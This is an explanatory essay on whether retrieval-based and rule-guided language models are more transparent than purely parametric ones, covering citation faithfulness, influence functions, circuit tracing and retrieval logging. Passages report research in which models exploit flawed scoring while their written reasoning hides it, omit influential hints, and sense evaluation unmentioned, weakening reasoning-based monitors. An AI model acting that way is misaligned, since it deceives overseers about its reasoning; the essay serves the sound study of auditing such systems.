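# Are retrieval-based and rule-guided language models more transparent than purely parametric ones?

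## The systems compared and what it means to inspect them

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one token, appends it and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are often many billions of numbers. Training adjusts them so that the model predicts a very large collection of text well. Anything the model outputs about tax law or the capital of Germany has to come from the weights or from the prompt, the text that a user or the surrounding software supplies.

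Some language models use other sources in addition to their weights. They search a collection of documents each time they answer, or they rely on explicit rules, either written in the prompt or run as a separate program. Supporters often call these systems more transparent because a person can read a document or a rule but can't tell what a single weight means by looking at it. How much this helps depends on which part of the system someone inspects and what they need to show.

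Suppose a benefits office refuses applications filed more than 30 days late unless it has granted a waiver. An applicant files 41 days late, but her file contains a letter from the office granting her a waiver, so the office should not refuse her for lateness. A language model could reach that decision in several ways, each of which leaves a different record.

### Answering from the weights alone

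A parametric model answers only from what training stored in its weights, or parameters. In *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) write this as y = f<sub>θ</sub>(x), where the output y depends on the input x and the weights θ, and on no outside data beyond the task itself.

At the benefits office, an official would paste the application and the letter into the prompt and ask for a decision. If the office's rule, or text like it, was in the training data, the model may apply it, but it may equally apply another office's deadline. The record consists of the prompt, the answer and any explanation the model wrote. The official could also obtain the weights, at least if the developer publishes them, but they contain no entry for late applications to look up. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) made this complaint in *REALM* about the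 models of their day. BERT, an early language model, could fill the gap in "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom", but because the network held such knowledge implicitly, it was hard to determine what it had stored and where. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) likewise describes knowledge in weights as hard to update and its provenance, meaning where an output came from, as difficult to trace.

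### Adding a document store

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches an external collection of texts, called the document store, before the model answers. A component called the retriever scores the texts by how well they match the question, and the system adds the best matches to the model's prompt.

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One neural network turned each chunk into a list of numbers, a second network did the same for the question, and the retriever ranked chunks by how well the two lists matched. A third network, with 400 million weights, produced the answer. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer y to a question x is approximately

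p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the few best passages z. Each passage counts in proportion to its relevance score, p(z | x), and the second factor is the probability of the answer given the question and that passage. Both factors come out of neural networks. The readable text thus sits between two components that are no easier to read than a parametric model: one that selected the passage and one that turned it into an answer.

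Most later systems drop the sum and paste the passages in front of the question. Asai and colleagues call this input augmentation and distinguish it from two less common designs. In intermediate fusion, the system feeds the passages into the network's middle layers as lists of numbers. In output interpolation, it blends the model's probabilities for the next token with probabilities from the store. *Reimagining Retrieval Augmented Language Models for Answering Queries* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the term semi-parametric for every model whose predictions depend on both its weights and an external source.

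For the late application, the retriever would search the office's policy manual. The model would receive the section on deadlines, answer that the waiver rules out a refusal, and cite the section. The record would include the ranked passages and the citation, which help explain some errors. If the manual gave the 30-day limit on one page and the waiver exception on another, the retriever might return only the page with the limit. An official reviewing the wrongful refusal could then see that the model never received the exception. If a parametric model made the same mistake, the official would have no such record to check.

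### Adding rules

A rule-guided model is meant to make decisions by following explicit rules. The easiest way to build one is to write the rule into the prompt: "Refuse applications filed more than 30 days late unless the office has granted a waiver." The model processes that sentence through next-token prediction, like the rest of its input. The record contains the rule's exact wording, the facts, the answer and perhaps a written rationale. The mechanism does not guarantee that the answer follows the rule or that the rationale describes how the model reached the answer.

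The other way takes the decision out of the language model's hands. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes such a system for legal eligibility. A language model reads the legislation and writes the rules as code. A solver, a program that derives conclusions from formal statements by fixed rules, then evaluates that code against the applicant's data and always gives the same result for the same data. The language model must tag every rule with the paragraph it came from, and a verification step resolves each tag to a document, a section and a direct quotation. The office's rule would look roughly like this:

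refuse if (days_late > 30) and not waiver

With days_late = 41 and waiver = true, the condition fails, so the solver does not refuse. The record holds the rule, its link to the manual, the two values and the derivation. Anyone can set waiver to false, rerun the program and get a refusal.

The record does not show where the two values came from. If a language model read the letter and set waiver to true, it did so by ordinary text prediction, and if it misread the letter, the derivation would be valid but the result wrong. Formalisation, the translation of the manual's sentence into code, can also introduce errors that the record does not show.

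A system may also include a solver that does very little of the reasoning. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, trained a small model to solve mathematical word problems using Prolog, a logic programming language. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model learned to reason in ordinary prose and call Prolog for the final computation. When they also rewarded symbolic structure, it wrote programs that an auditor could follow in full, but it got fewer answers right. In the benefits office, the equivalent of the first result would be a model that decides the case in prose and passes the solver the single line "refuse = false", leaving a trace that is valid but almost empty.

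### What the proponents promised

In an early claim for retrieval, Lewis and colleagues described their system's external memory as "human-readable" and "human-writable" because it consisted of raw text. They said the first property gave the model "a form of interpretability", and the second let an editor change what the system drew on. To test the second, they asked the system who held each of 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using a Wikipedia index from either date. It answered 70% correctly for the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% for the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. For this kind of question, then, the index largely determined the answer. But on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system also got 11.8% right in cases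 where no retrieved document contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues counted that as a strength, and it does help accuracy, but it also makes the system harder to audit. The answer may have come from clues in the passages or from the weights, and an auditor can't tell which by reading the passages.

In a position paper, Asai and colleagues propose that retrieval-augmented models replace parametric ones. One weakness they list in parametric models is that the outputs are hard to verify, because they are long, assertive and plausible, and come without provenance. Retrieval is supposed to help by letting people or automatic checkers compare the answer with the retrieved passages. They also cite earlier findings that models which use evidence while answering give more accurate attributions than systems which search for supporting documents afterwards. This is a fairly modest promise, since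 it concerns whether a reader can check that an answer is right, and they acknowledge that adding passages to the start of a prompt often results in statements the passages do not support.

Tan and colleagues proposed a design, PostText, that would return each answer together with the data that caused it. They concede that nobody had yet built a system to validate the claim of better explainability. When they tested a first version, they graded the answers but not their provenance.

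The case for rules comes from neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with explicit symbols and logic. In *Neurosymbolic AI* (2023), Sheth, Roy and Gaur argue that symbolic structures enable "traceability and auditing of the AI system's decisions". A regulator could check compliance using an audit trail of inputs, outputs and intermediate steps. Sheth and colleagues rate explainability to users as low when developers compress symbolic knowledge into a neural network, because the network no longer retains the full meaning of the symbols in explicit form. They rate it as medium when a language model passes tasks to a separate solver, because the result depends on how well the model parses the request and relates it to the concepts of the domain. They rate it as high only for pipelines that train all components together. These ratings are judgments, and the one measurement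 they offer is of expert satisfaction. Experts were satisfied with 70% of responses from a jointly trained mental-health system, against 47% for language models in looser pipelines, but satisfaction with a response is no evidence that its audit trail is accurate.

More recent papers differ in how much they claim. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) calls on researchers to stop explaining trained models after the fact and instead build auditable ones, with checkpoints where a person can understand an intermediate result and intervene on it. Ideally, a person could then trace a bad outcome to the step responsible. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) regard neurosymbolic models as typically "interpretable by design" if the symbolic reasoning is of bounded complexity and the neural and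 symbolic parts give the symbols the same meaning. Even then, they write, the explanation is faithful only to the symbolic computation and does not cover how the neural part produced its symbols.

### Reading, replaying, checking support, showing cause

Much of the disagreement about transparency dissolves once one separates four things an inspector may want.

**Reading the stored content.** An official can open the manual, confirm that it contains the 30-day rule and correct outdated pages. Reading the manual shows what information the system had available, but nothing about any particular decision.

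**Replaying the steps.** Guan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NormCode*, define auditability as the ability to trace what each step of a workflow received and did. They argue that ordinary chains of language-model calls are not auditable in this sense, because context accumulates until nobody can reconstruct what a given step received. They propose a planning language in which each step receives only the inputs that the plan explicitly passes to it. Replaying the steps of such a plan can show where the waiver letter dropped out of the file. If a step is itself a call to a language model, however, the replay shows only its input and output. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) likewise distinguishes a symbolic process trace, which is faithful by construction, from a language model's rationale, which is reconstructed afterwards and may misdescribe the computation.

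**Checking support** means comparing the output with a source or rule to determine whether that source or rule justifies it, regardless of how the output arose. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built such a check for CalFresh, California's version of federal food assistance. Counties must send applicants a notice explaining each decision, and this notice is often the only justification the public sees. They used a language model to encode the eligibility regulations as logic, reconstructed notices and case facts from 50 published appeal decisions, and used a solver to check whether the explanation, facts and law were consistent. If they are not, the solver returns a smallest set of conflicting conditions, which the system maps back to the legal provisions. A failed check means that the explanation does not justify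 the decision, but the decision may still be right. For example, if the benefits office refused the applicant "for filing 41 days late", the check would fail because of her waiver, though her income might have disqualified her anyway.

**Showing cause.** Tan and colleagues set a counterfactual requirement that the model's prediction should have changed if it had not used a piece of data. This is the most demanding of the four. However, they point out that if two documents contain the same fact, deleting either may leave the answer unchanged, even though the model relied on one of them. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence than a changed one.

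### Support without influence

Researchers have used the word "attribution" for both support and cause, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates them. A corroborative source supports the output by containing the same words, a valid paraphrase, or text from which the output follows. A contributive source helped to produce the output. For example, if a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, any reliable astronomy page corroborates that answer, whichever model or person gave it. Whether a page contributed depends on the particular model. Worledge and colleagues define contribution for training documents, by comparison with a model trained without the document. The document contributed if that model would answer "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if it would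 answer "3,475,000 metres", which has the same content as the original answer. The distinction also applies to passages that a system retrieves while it answers.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim. It is faithful if the system also retrieved that document and the document had a causal effect on the claim. In their example, a system is asked "What is the capital of Germany?", retrieves a document that says Berlin, answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from its weights regardless and then attached a document that happened to agree. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalisation, and its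 rate reached 57% in one of their tests. The reader sees the same answer and citation in both cases, so comparing the claim with the source cannot show which process occurred. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the idea that a cited document influenced the statement "a critical, unverified assumption".

An experiment can sometimes show whether a model used the passage it cites. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) use counterfactual substitution, in which they replace a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and ask the model the question again. The benefits office could do the same with a second applicant, who is 41 days late and has no waiver. The model refuses him and cites the manual. The office changes "30 days" to "60 days" in the copy of the manual that the system searches, then reruns the case. If the model now accepts the application, the manual governed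 the decision. If it still refuses him for missing a 30-day limit, the limit came from somewhere other than the passage it cites.

Abbas and colleagues hold that a passage that agrees with a claim cannot confirm it unless the model used the passage to produce the claim. That seems too strong, because the applicant who wants to know whether his refusal was lawful can check the cited section, whatever happened inside the model. But when the office amends its manual, it expects the next decision to follow the new text, and a correct citation under the old text does not show that it will.

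## What can be inspected in a model that has only its weights

If the benefits office used a parametric model, it would have no manual to amend before rerunning the case. An investigator could still examine the model's training text, the numbers the network calculates while producing an answer, and any explanation the model writes. One company has also trained a model with a readable layer inside it. Most of this work requires access that the office would not normally have. Anyone can read a written explanation, but studying the internal numbers requires the weights, and searching the training text requires the corpus, which few developers publish.

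### Tracing an answer to training text

Suppose the model refuses the applicant and states a 30-day limit, and the office wants to know which training documents taught it that limit. The direct test, following Worledge and colleagues' definition of contribution, is to retrain the model without a suspected document. Nobody can afford to do this for every document in a large corpus. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, give the standard formula:

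I(z<sub>train</sub>, z<sub>test</sub>) = −∇L(z<sub>train</sub>)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z<sub>test</sub>)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The two gradients, marked ∇, describe how a small change in each weight would alter the loss on the training document and on the answer being investigated. H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves as the weights change, and its inverse converts the document's gradient into an estimate of how far the weights would move if the document had counted slightly more in training. The score estimates how much that move would change the loss on the answer. A negative score means the document made the answer more likely.

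The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion weights, so researchers approximate it layer by layer. An auditor who has the weights, the answer and the training documents gets a ranking of the documents by score. Chen and colleagues warn that the scores "do not inherently imply causality", and tested their own scores by retraining the model.

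They used Pythia, a family of open models, with 14 million to 160 million weights, and studied a component called an induction head rather than an answer. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, it raises the probability of "B". They retrained the models through the period when these heads normally form, leaving out the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total. The heads formed later or more weakly. Leaving out the same number of random samples made almost no difference, and duplicating the high-scoring samples made the heads form faster. The scores had therefore identified text that helped cause the heads to form.

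However, the models eventually reached similar levels of this ability with or without the extra or missing samples. Chen and colleagues conclude that high-scoring samples change how fast the heads emerge, but that whether they eventually form depends on the training data as a whole. If the 30-day limit behaved the same way, the office could identify the most influential handbook, but a model trained without it would still learn the limit from other pages. The top samples also included repetitive XML code and a meaningless string that repeated the same four letters. Such text makes sense as training for a copying skill, but it shows that influential text need not resemble a recognisable source. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, the sizes that matter most to an auditor, the researchers skipped the retraining because of its cost and only looked at what kind of text scored highly,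 so the influence scores at those sizes remain unconfirmed.

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the model's own words. OLMoTrace, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's open OLMo models. It searches the full training corpus, trillions of tokens, for the longest passages that match parts of an answer word for word. A prebuilt index lets it finish in seconds. The user sees the matching phrases highlighted in the answer, with the documents that contain them.

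A match proves that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the model got it from that document. Liu and colleagues caution against treating matches as causes or citations. "More than 30 days late" probably occurs in thousands of documents, and the model could also have assembled it from common words. Nor does the absence of a match prove that the model did not learn from a document, since a model that learned the limit from a handbook and paraphrased it would leave no match. The tool is most useful for long, distinctive passages, which a model is unlikely to reproduce without having memorised them.

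### Finding the components that produced an answer

Training text may explain how a model came to associate lateness with refusal, but the office may want to know whether the waiver letter affected this decision. To find out, an investigator has to look at activations, the numbers the network calculates as it processes a particular prompt.

A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the model's activations. A probe might distinguish prompts with a waiver from prompts without one almost perfectly, but that would show only that the information was present in the network. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may ignore a property entirely even when a probe reads it with perfect accuracy. They also cite experiments in which probes read information from randomised representations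 with high accuracy.

Activation patching directly tests whether the model uses the information in a component. The investigator runs the model once with the waiver letter and once without it, copies the value of one component from the second run into the first, and checks whether the decision changes. If it does, that component carried something that mattered to the outcome. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) notes that each component needs its own run of the model, which makes the method difficult to apply to many components. Components can also interact, so a complete account of n components would require testing every combination, which takes 2<sup>n</sup> runs, or more than 10<sup>30</sup> for 100 components. Gradient methods estimate the effect of all components in a single backward pass, but they can miss the ones that matter.

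Arora and colleagues instead train a score for each component. At every training step they pick a random number k, leave roughly the k highest-scoring components alone, and push the others towards the values they took on a contrasting prompt. They then adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original behaviour. The resulting ranking of components by importance scored 5.6 on a benchmark for locating important components, against 1.95 for the next-best entry. They also applied the method to the weights of a Llama model from Meta that had been fine-tuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Restoring 1% of the weights to their values before fine-tuning removed the refusals while preserving the model's other abilities. This is strong causal evidence about the part of a purely parametric model that supposedly cannot be inspected. But the method only shows where a behaviour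 is located, so an official who learned which weights were responsible for refusing late applications would still not know what rule those weights implement.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced circuit tracing in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to help people interpret a model's internal calculations. They train a second network to imitate those calculations using units called features, many of which respond to something a person can name. For a given prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, discard the weak connections, and draw the rest as a graph. Because the graph describes the second network, they test it by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

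The best-known example comes from a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The word "Texas" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the intermediate step was part of the computation. The graph also contained a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that the model partly reasoned and partly recalled.

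For an auditor, that experiment resembles changing a fact in a retrieved document, except that the fact is inside the network and somebody has to find it first. That search often fails, and the Anthropic researchers obtained a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement network also imitates the original imperfectly. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, the best replacement network reached 59% token accuracy, in line with Anthropic's results. The features themselves may also vary between attempts. Madsen and colleagues cite work on sparse autoencoders, a closely related way of splitting activations into features, in which different random starting points produced different sets of features. If two investigators can obtain different features from the same network, a readable graph needs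 to be tested by intervention before anyone relies on it.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning is by far the easiest record to read, and an official could compare it with the case file in minutes. But like any rationale a model writes, it may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular option. They counted only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, because the hint had evidently influenced it. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25%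 of those cases on average, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In another experiment, they trained models on tasks whose scoring had an exploitable flaw. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks their reasoning mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

At the benefits office, the hint could be a caseworker's note saying that the applicant "seems unreliable". A model might refuse her because of that note but write a sensible explanation about deadlines that never mentions it. The office could discover the note's influence only by removing it and running the case again. This test works as well for a parametric model as for any other, but somebody has to suspect the note first.

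A model can easily leave a hint out of its written reasoning, because it can adopt the suggested answer without working anything out. If a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, the model has to write at least some of them down, and its answer then depends partly on that text. This safeguard is weakening. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

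### Building named concepts into the model

All of these methods examine a network that was not trained to be inspected. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, argue that this makes the methods unreliable. Ordinary training rewards accurate prediction, whether or not the network organises its calculations in units that people recognise. Two equally accurate models can yield contradictory explanations of the same answer. The team's alternative is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights and a layer of named concepts between the main network and its output.

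Steerling's developers first generated hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into a vocabulary of more than 33,000 concepts, each with a short label, a one-sentence description and a set of typical words. The concepts range from broad topics like politics to narrow ones like ranked-choice ballot counting, and some concern style, such as sarcasm. The developers then trained an annotator to label chunks of text with these concepts and applied it to more than a trillion tokens of training data. Steerling learned from this labeled data to predict concepts along with words.

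Before a language model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. In Steerling, the score ℓ of a token y is a sum:

ℓ<sub>y</sub> = Σ<sub>c</sub> φ<sub>c</sub>(y) + ρ(y)

φ<sub>c</sub>(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the remainder, the part of the score that the model does not assign to any concept. To take invented numbers, the score for "refuse" might consist of +3.1 from a concept for filing deadlines, −0.8 from one for waivers, and +0.5 from the remainder, making 2.8. If the office switched off the waiver concept, the score would rise to 3.6. The prediction is exact because the final scores really are computed by this addition, whereas a probe or a feature graph only approximates what the network does. The same design lets a developer strengthen or suppress a concept to change the model's behaviour without retraining.

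The split is arithmetically exact, but it does not explain why each concept is as active as it is. The main network decides that, and it is an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models. The split could show that the deadline concept pushed towards refusal, but not why the network weighted it so heavily in a case with a valid waiver. Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim people can understand the whole model. The concepts are also mostly topics, so an official cannot tell from the label "filing deadlines" whether the model applied a limit of 30 days or 60.

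The labels can also be incomplete. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, a problem known as concept leakage. The split would still correctly predict what happens when someone turns that concept down, but a reader would misunderstand why. This would matter a great deal in a benefits decision if a concept labelled "late filing" also encoded something about the applicant's background.

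The sum would stay exact even if almost the entire score came from the remainder, ρ(y), but the named concepts would then explain almost nothing. Madsen and colleagues therefore count a model as interpretable only if the attributed variables account for at least a set fraction of the prediction and the model reports the remainder. In their experiments, the share of the prediction that passed through concepts rose with training compute. An average share is little evidence about a particular refusal, though, so an auditor would want the remainder for the tokens that decided it.

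For the question about the waiver letter, Steerling's training on masked text may be more useful than its concepts. Investigators often test how much part of a prompt matters by deleting it or replacing it with filler. But the model may never have been trained on prompts damaged in this way, so its response may be weak evidence of how it uses the intact prompt. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens, so masked passages are a normal input for it. An official could mask the letter, measure how much the score for "refuse" changes, and attribute the change to the missing information with more confidence than in an ordinary model.

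Steerling can also retrieve the training documents whose internal representations are closest to that of its answer. Madsen and colleagues describe this under the heading "Similarity not causation" and do not claim that the documents influenced the answer. An official can see from the list which documents the model represents as similar to the answer. A handbook could rank first even if the model learned nothing from it, much as a retrieved passage can agree with an answer that came from the weights.

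The concept layer appears to add little to the model's size and to reduce its performance only slightly. It takes up 4% of the model's weights, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that this share would fall below 1% in a model as large as the largest current ones. On standard benchmarks, Steerling's average comes within about 10% of that of open models of similar size. Those models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training. The team tested the layer's effect more directly by training models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small penalty that stayed fixed as scale increased. Extending this result to models with far more than 8 billion weights is an extrapolation, though a fairly well-supported one.

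### Translating internal activity into text

Few deployed models have a concept layer, so most investigators still have to work with networks that developers trained only to perform well. Researchers disagree about how much they will eventually be able to learn from those networks. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been too pessimistic. Researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, but Cammarata attributes the classic evidence for this mainly to flaws in one early image model and to weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that model's last layer became easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons are also interpretable in language models with up to trillions of weights.

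Tests on practical tasks support a more limited claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons in open models and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and most seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An office that deletes an outdated page from its manual can check that the page is gone, but if it tries to delete the same rule from a model's weights, the model's refusal to state the rule is poor evidence that the rule has been removed.

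A newer approach, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), uses language models to describe the activations. It starts with two copies of the model under investigation. One learns to turn a set of activations into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training optimizes the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the activations. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated when its written reasoning did not mention this.

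Training does not explicitly reward the descriptions for being true or even readable, so a description could contain enough information for the second copy to rebuild the activations and still mislead a person about what they mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they corroborated their audit findings with independent methods. Such corroboration is essential because each description is itself the output of a language model. Other tools read out concepts without generating sentences. The J++ lens applies a fixed linear calculation to a layer's activations to identify the intermediate concepts the model uses in its reasoning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that it does this more reliably than their team's earlier J-lens.

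Anthropic's interpretability team now puts much of its effort into tools like these. For years its main goal was to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey writes that this has proved difficult, and that the team has shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". Lindsey considers translating internal activity into text much more tractable. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it runs on its deployed models on such tools, though its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defence.

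## The document store and the search step

In a retrieval system, ordinary software runs the search outside the language model and can save every intermediate result, so people can find out what text the model received without interpreting its activations. A benefits office that keeps these results can check which parts of its manual the model received, but it may still be unable to explain why the search left out the relevant part.

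### From the manual to the prompt

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits the manual into passages, and a badly placed split can separate the 30-day limit from its waiver exception. The log should therefore identify each passage by its document, document version, and start and end points.

The system then builds an index. A keyword index lists the words in each passage. A dense index, like the one Lewis and colleagues built, stores a vector for each passage, which is a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers that a neural network called the encoder computes from the text. The log has to include the encoder's name and version, because re-encoding the documents with a different model "silently invalidates" every earlier comparison, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

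When a question arrives, the system forms a query, filters out passages the user isn't allowed to see, scores the rest and sends the highest-scoring few to the model. In *ragR* (2026), a retrieval package for the R programming language, the caller sets how many passages to return and can also set a minimum score. With a limit of five, the sixth-ranked passage never reaches the model, so the log should include these settings too.

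*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists what else to keep: the passages retrieved, their source documents and scores, the access filter, the prompt and its template, and the model's configuration. It argues that the EU AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems presuppose such a record. Web pages change without notice, so *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends also recording the time, the locale, and each page's rank and hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does).

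A list of document names doesn't show what text the model received, because systems often shorten what they retrieve. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning, 2026) tested a system that gave the model at most 1,200 characters of each document. If the waiver exception started at character 1,500, the log would list the right document even though the model never received the exception.

### Scoring two passages

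Suppose the query is "refuse application filed 41 days late", and the manual contains these two passages:

- Limit passage: "Refuse an application filed more than 30 days late."
- Waiver passage: "An application covered by a waiver counts as on time."

BM25, a keyword formula from the 1990s that is still in wide use, adds up a contribution from each word t that the query q shares with the passage d:

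score(q, d) = Σ<sub>t</sub> idf(t) · f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length divided by the average length, and k and b are constants set in advance. The fraction increases each time the word is repeated, but by less each time, and it is smaller for longer passages. The factor idf(t) is larger for rarer words. In a common version, it equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages in the store and n is the number that contain the word.

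If both passages are of average length, the fraction equals 1 for any word that occurs once, and each shared word simply contributes its idf. With invented word counts for a store of 1,000 passages, the scores would be:

| Query word | Passages containing it | Limit passage | Waiver passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | 50 | 3.0 | 0 |
| application | 400 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| filed | 150 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 41 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
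| days | 200 | 1.6 | 0 |
| late | 40 | 3.2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **10.6** | **0.9** |

The table fully explains the ranking. The waiver passage scores badly because it shares only one common word with the query. An official can work out a fix by hand. If 10 passages contain "waiver", adding that word to the query would raise the waiver passage's score to 5.5, which might put it in the top few.

A dense retriever instead turns the query into a vector and takes its inner product with each passage's vector. That means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. With three invented dimensions, the query might be (0.8, 0.1, 0.5), the limit passage (0.7, 0.2, 0.6) and the waiver passage (0.3, 0.9, 0.2). The scores are then:

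- Limit passage: 0.56 + 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.88
- Waiver passage: 0.24 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.43

Anyone can check this sum too. It shows that the limit passage ranked first mainly because of the first dimension, but that dimension has no label. Training adjusted all the numbers together to place queries near useful passages, so no single number has to correspond to lateness or waivers. The official also can't predict how adding "waiver" to the query would change the result, because the encoder would recompute the whole vector. However, a dense retriever can match a query about waivers to a page that only uses the word "dispensation", which BM25 would not count as a match.

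### Replaying a search

An unexplained score can still be reproducible. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang and Tallent (2025) tested whether dense searches return the same results each time by running every query five times against a fixed collection with fixed random seeds. Every index they tested returned identical rankings in all five runs, including on graphics processors and across four machines. These included approximate indexes, which many systems use to save time by not comparing the query with every passage, and which are often suspected when results vary.

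Changing the store or the encoder altered the results. When the researchers added about 2,000 documents to an index of about 8,000, roughly 80% of the original top 50 results stayed in the top 50 on average. These kept their relative order, so new documents had only pushed out some of the old ones. Changing the encoder had a larger effect, since any two of the three they compared shared only 43–54% of their top 50 results. An office that has since updated its manual or its encoder therefore cannot reproduce last year's search unless it kept the old versions.

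Even repeating the search exactly may not reproduce the answer. Ning put 400 questions to a system that searched either one-seventh of a web collection or all of it. Repeated searches of the same store returned identical text, but two answers based on that text differed in meaning about 11% of the time because the language model's output varies between runs. Answers based on different stores differed about 21% of the time. For 40 of the questions, the model gave the same answer both times with the small store and a different answer both times with the large one. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, so an office that monitored accuracy alone would have missed most of these changes. To review a particular refusal, the office needs the original answer as well as the means to repeat the search.

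### Why a passage went missing

A good log lets an auditor tell whether the search failed or the language model, called the "reader", made an error. The reader may have received the waiver passage and still refused the applicant, perhaps without using the passage.

BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022) made this separation experimentally in *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* They used questions that require several facts, such as what type of body Phobos is. To answer "a moon", a system needs to know that Phobos orbits Mars, that Mars is a planet, and that moons orbit planets. A retriever that looks for similarity to the question tends to pick other sentences about Phobos and miss the general facts. Even when they told each retriever how many statements to select, the best one reached only 47% accuracy on the question-answering task. The readers also made mistakes, even when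 they received exactly the statements they needed. These models are now old, but the waiver passage presents the same difficulty because it decides the case without resembling the question.

If the office kept the old store, it can investigate whether the waiver passage was missing from the store, was removed by the access filter, or ranked ninth when the model received only five passages. With BM25, the office can see which words account for the passage's lower rank, but with a dense retriever it has only a score of 0.43. Somebody also has to know that the waiver passage exists before they can look for it, which isn't obvious from five plausible passages about late applications.

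### What dense retrievers favour

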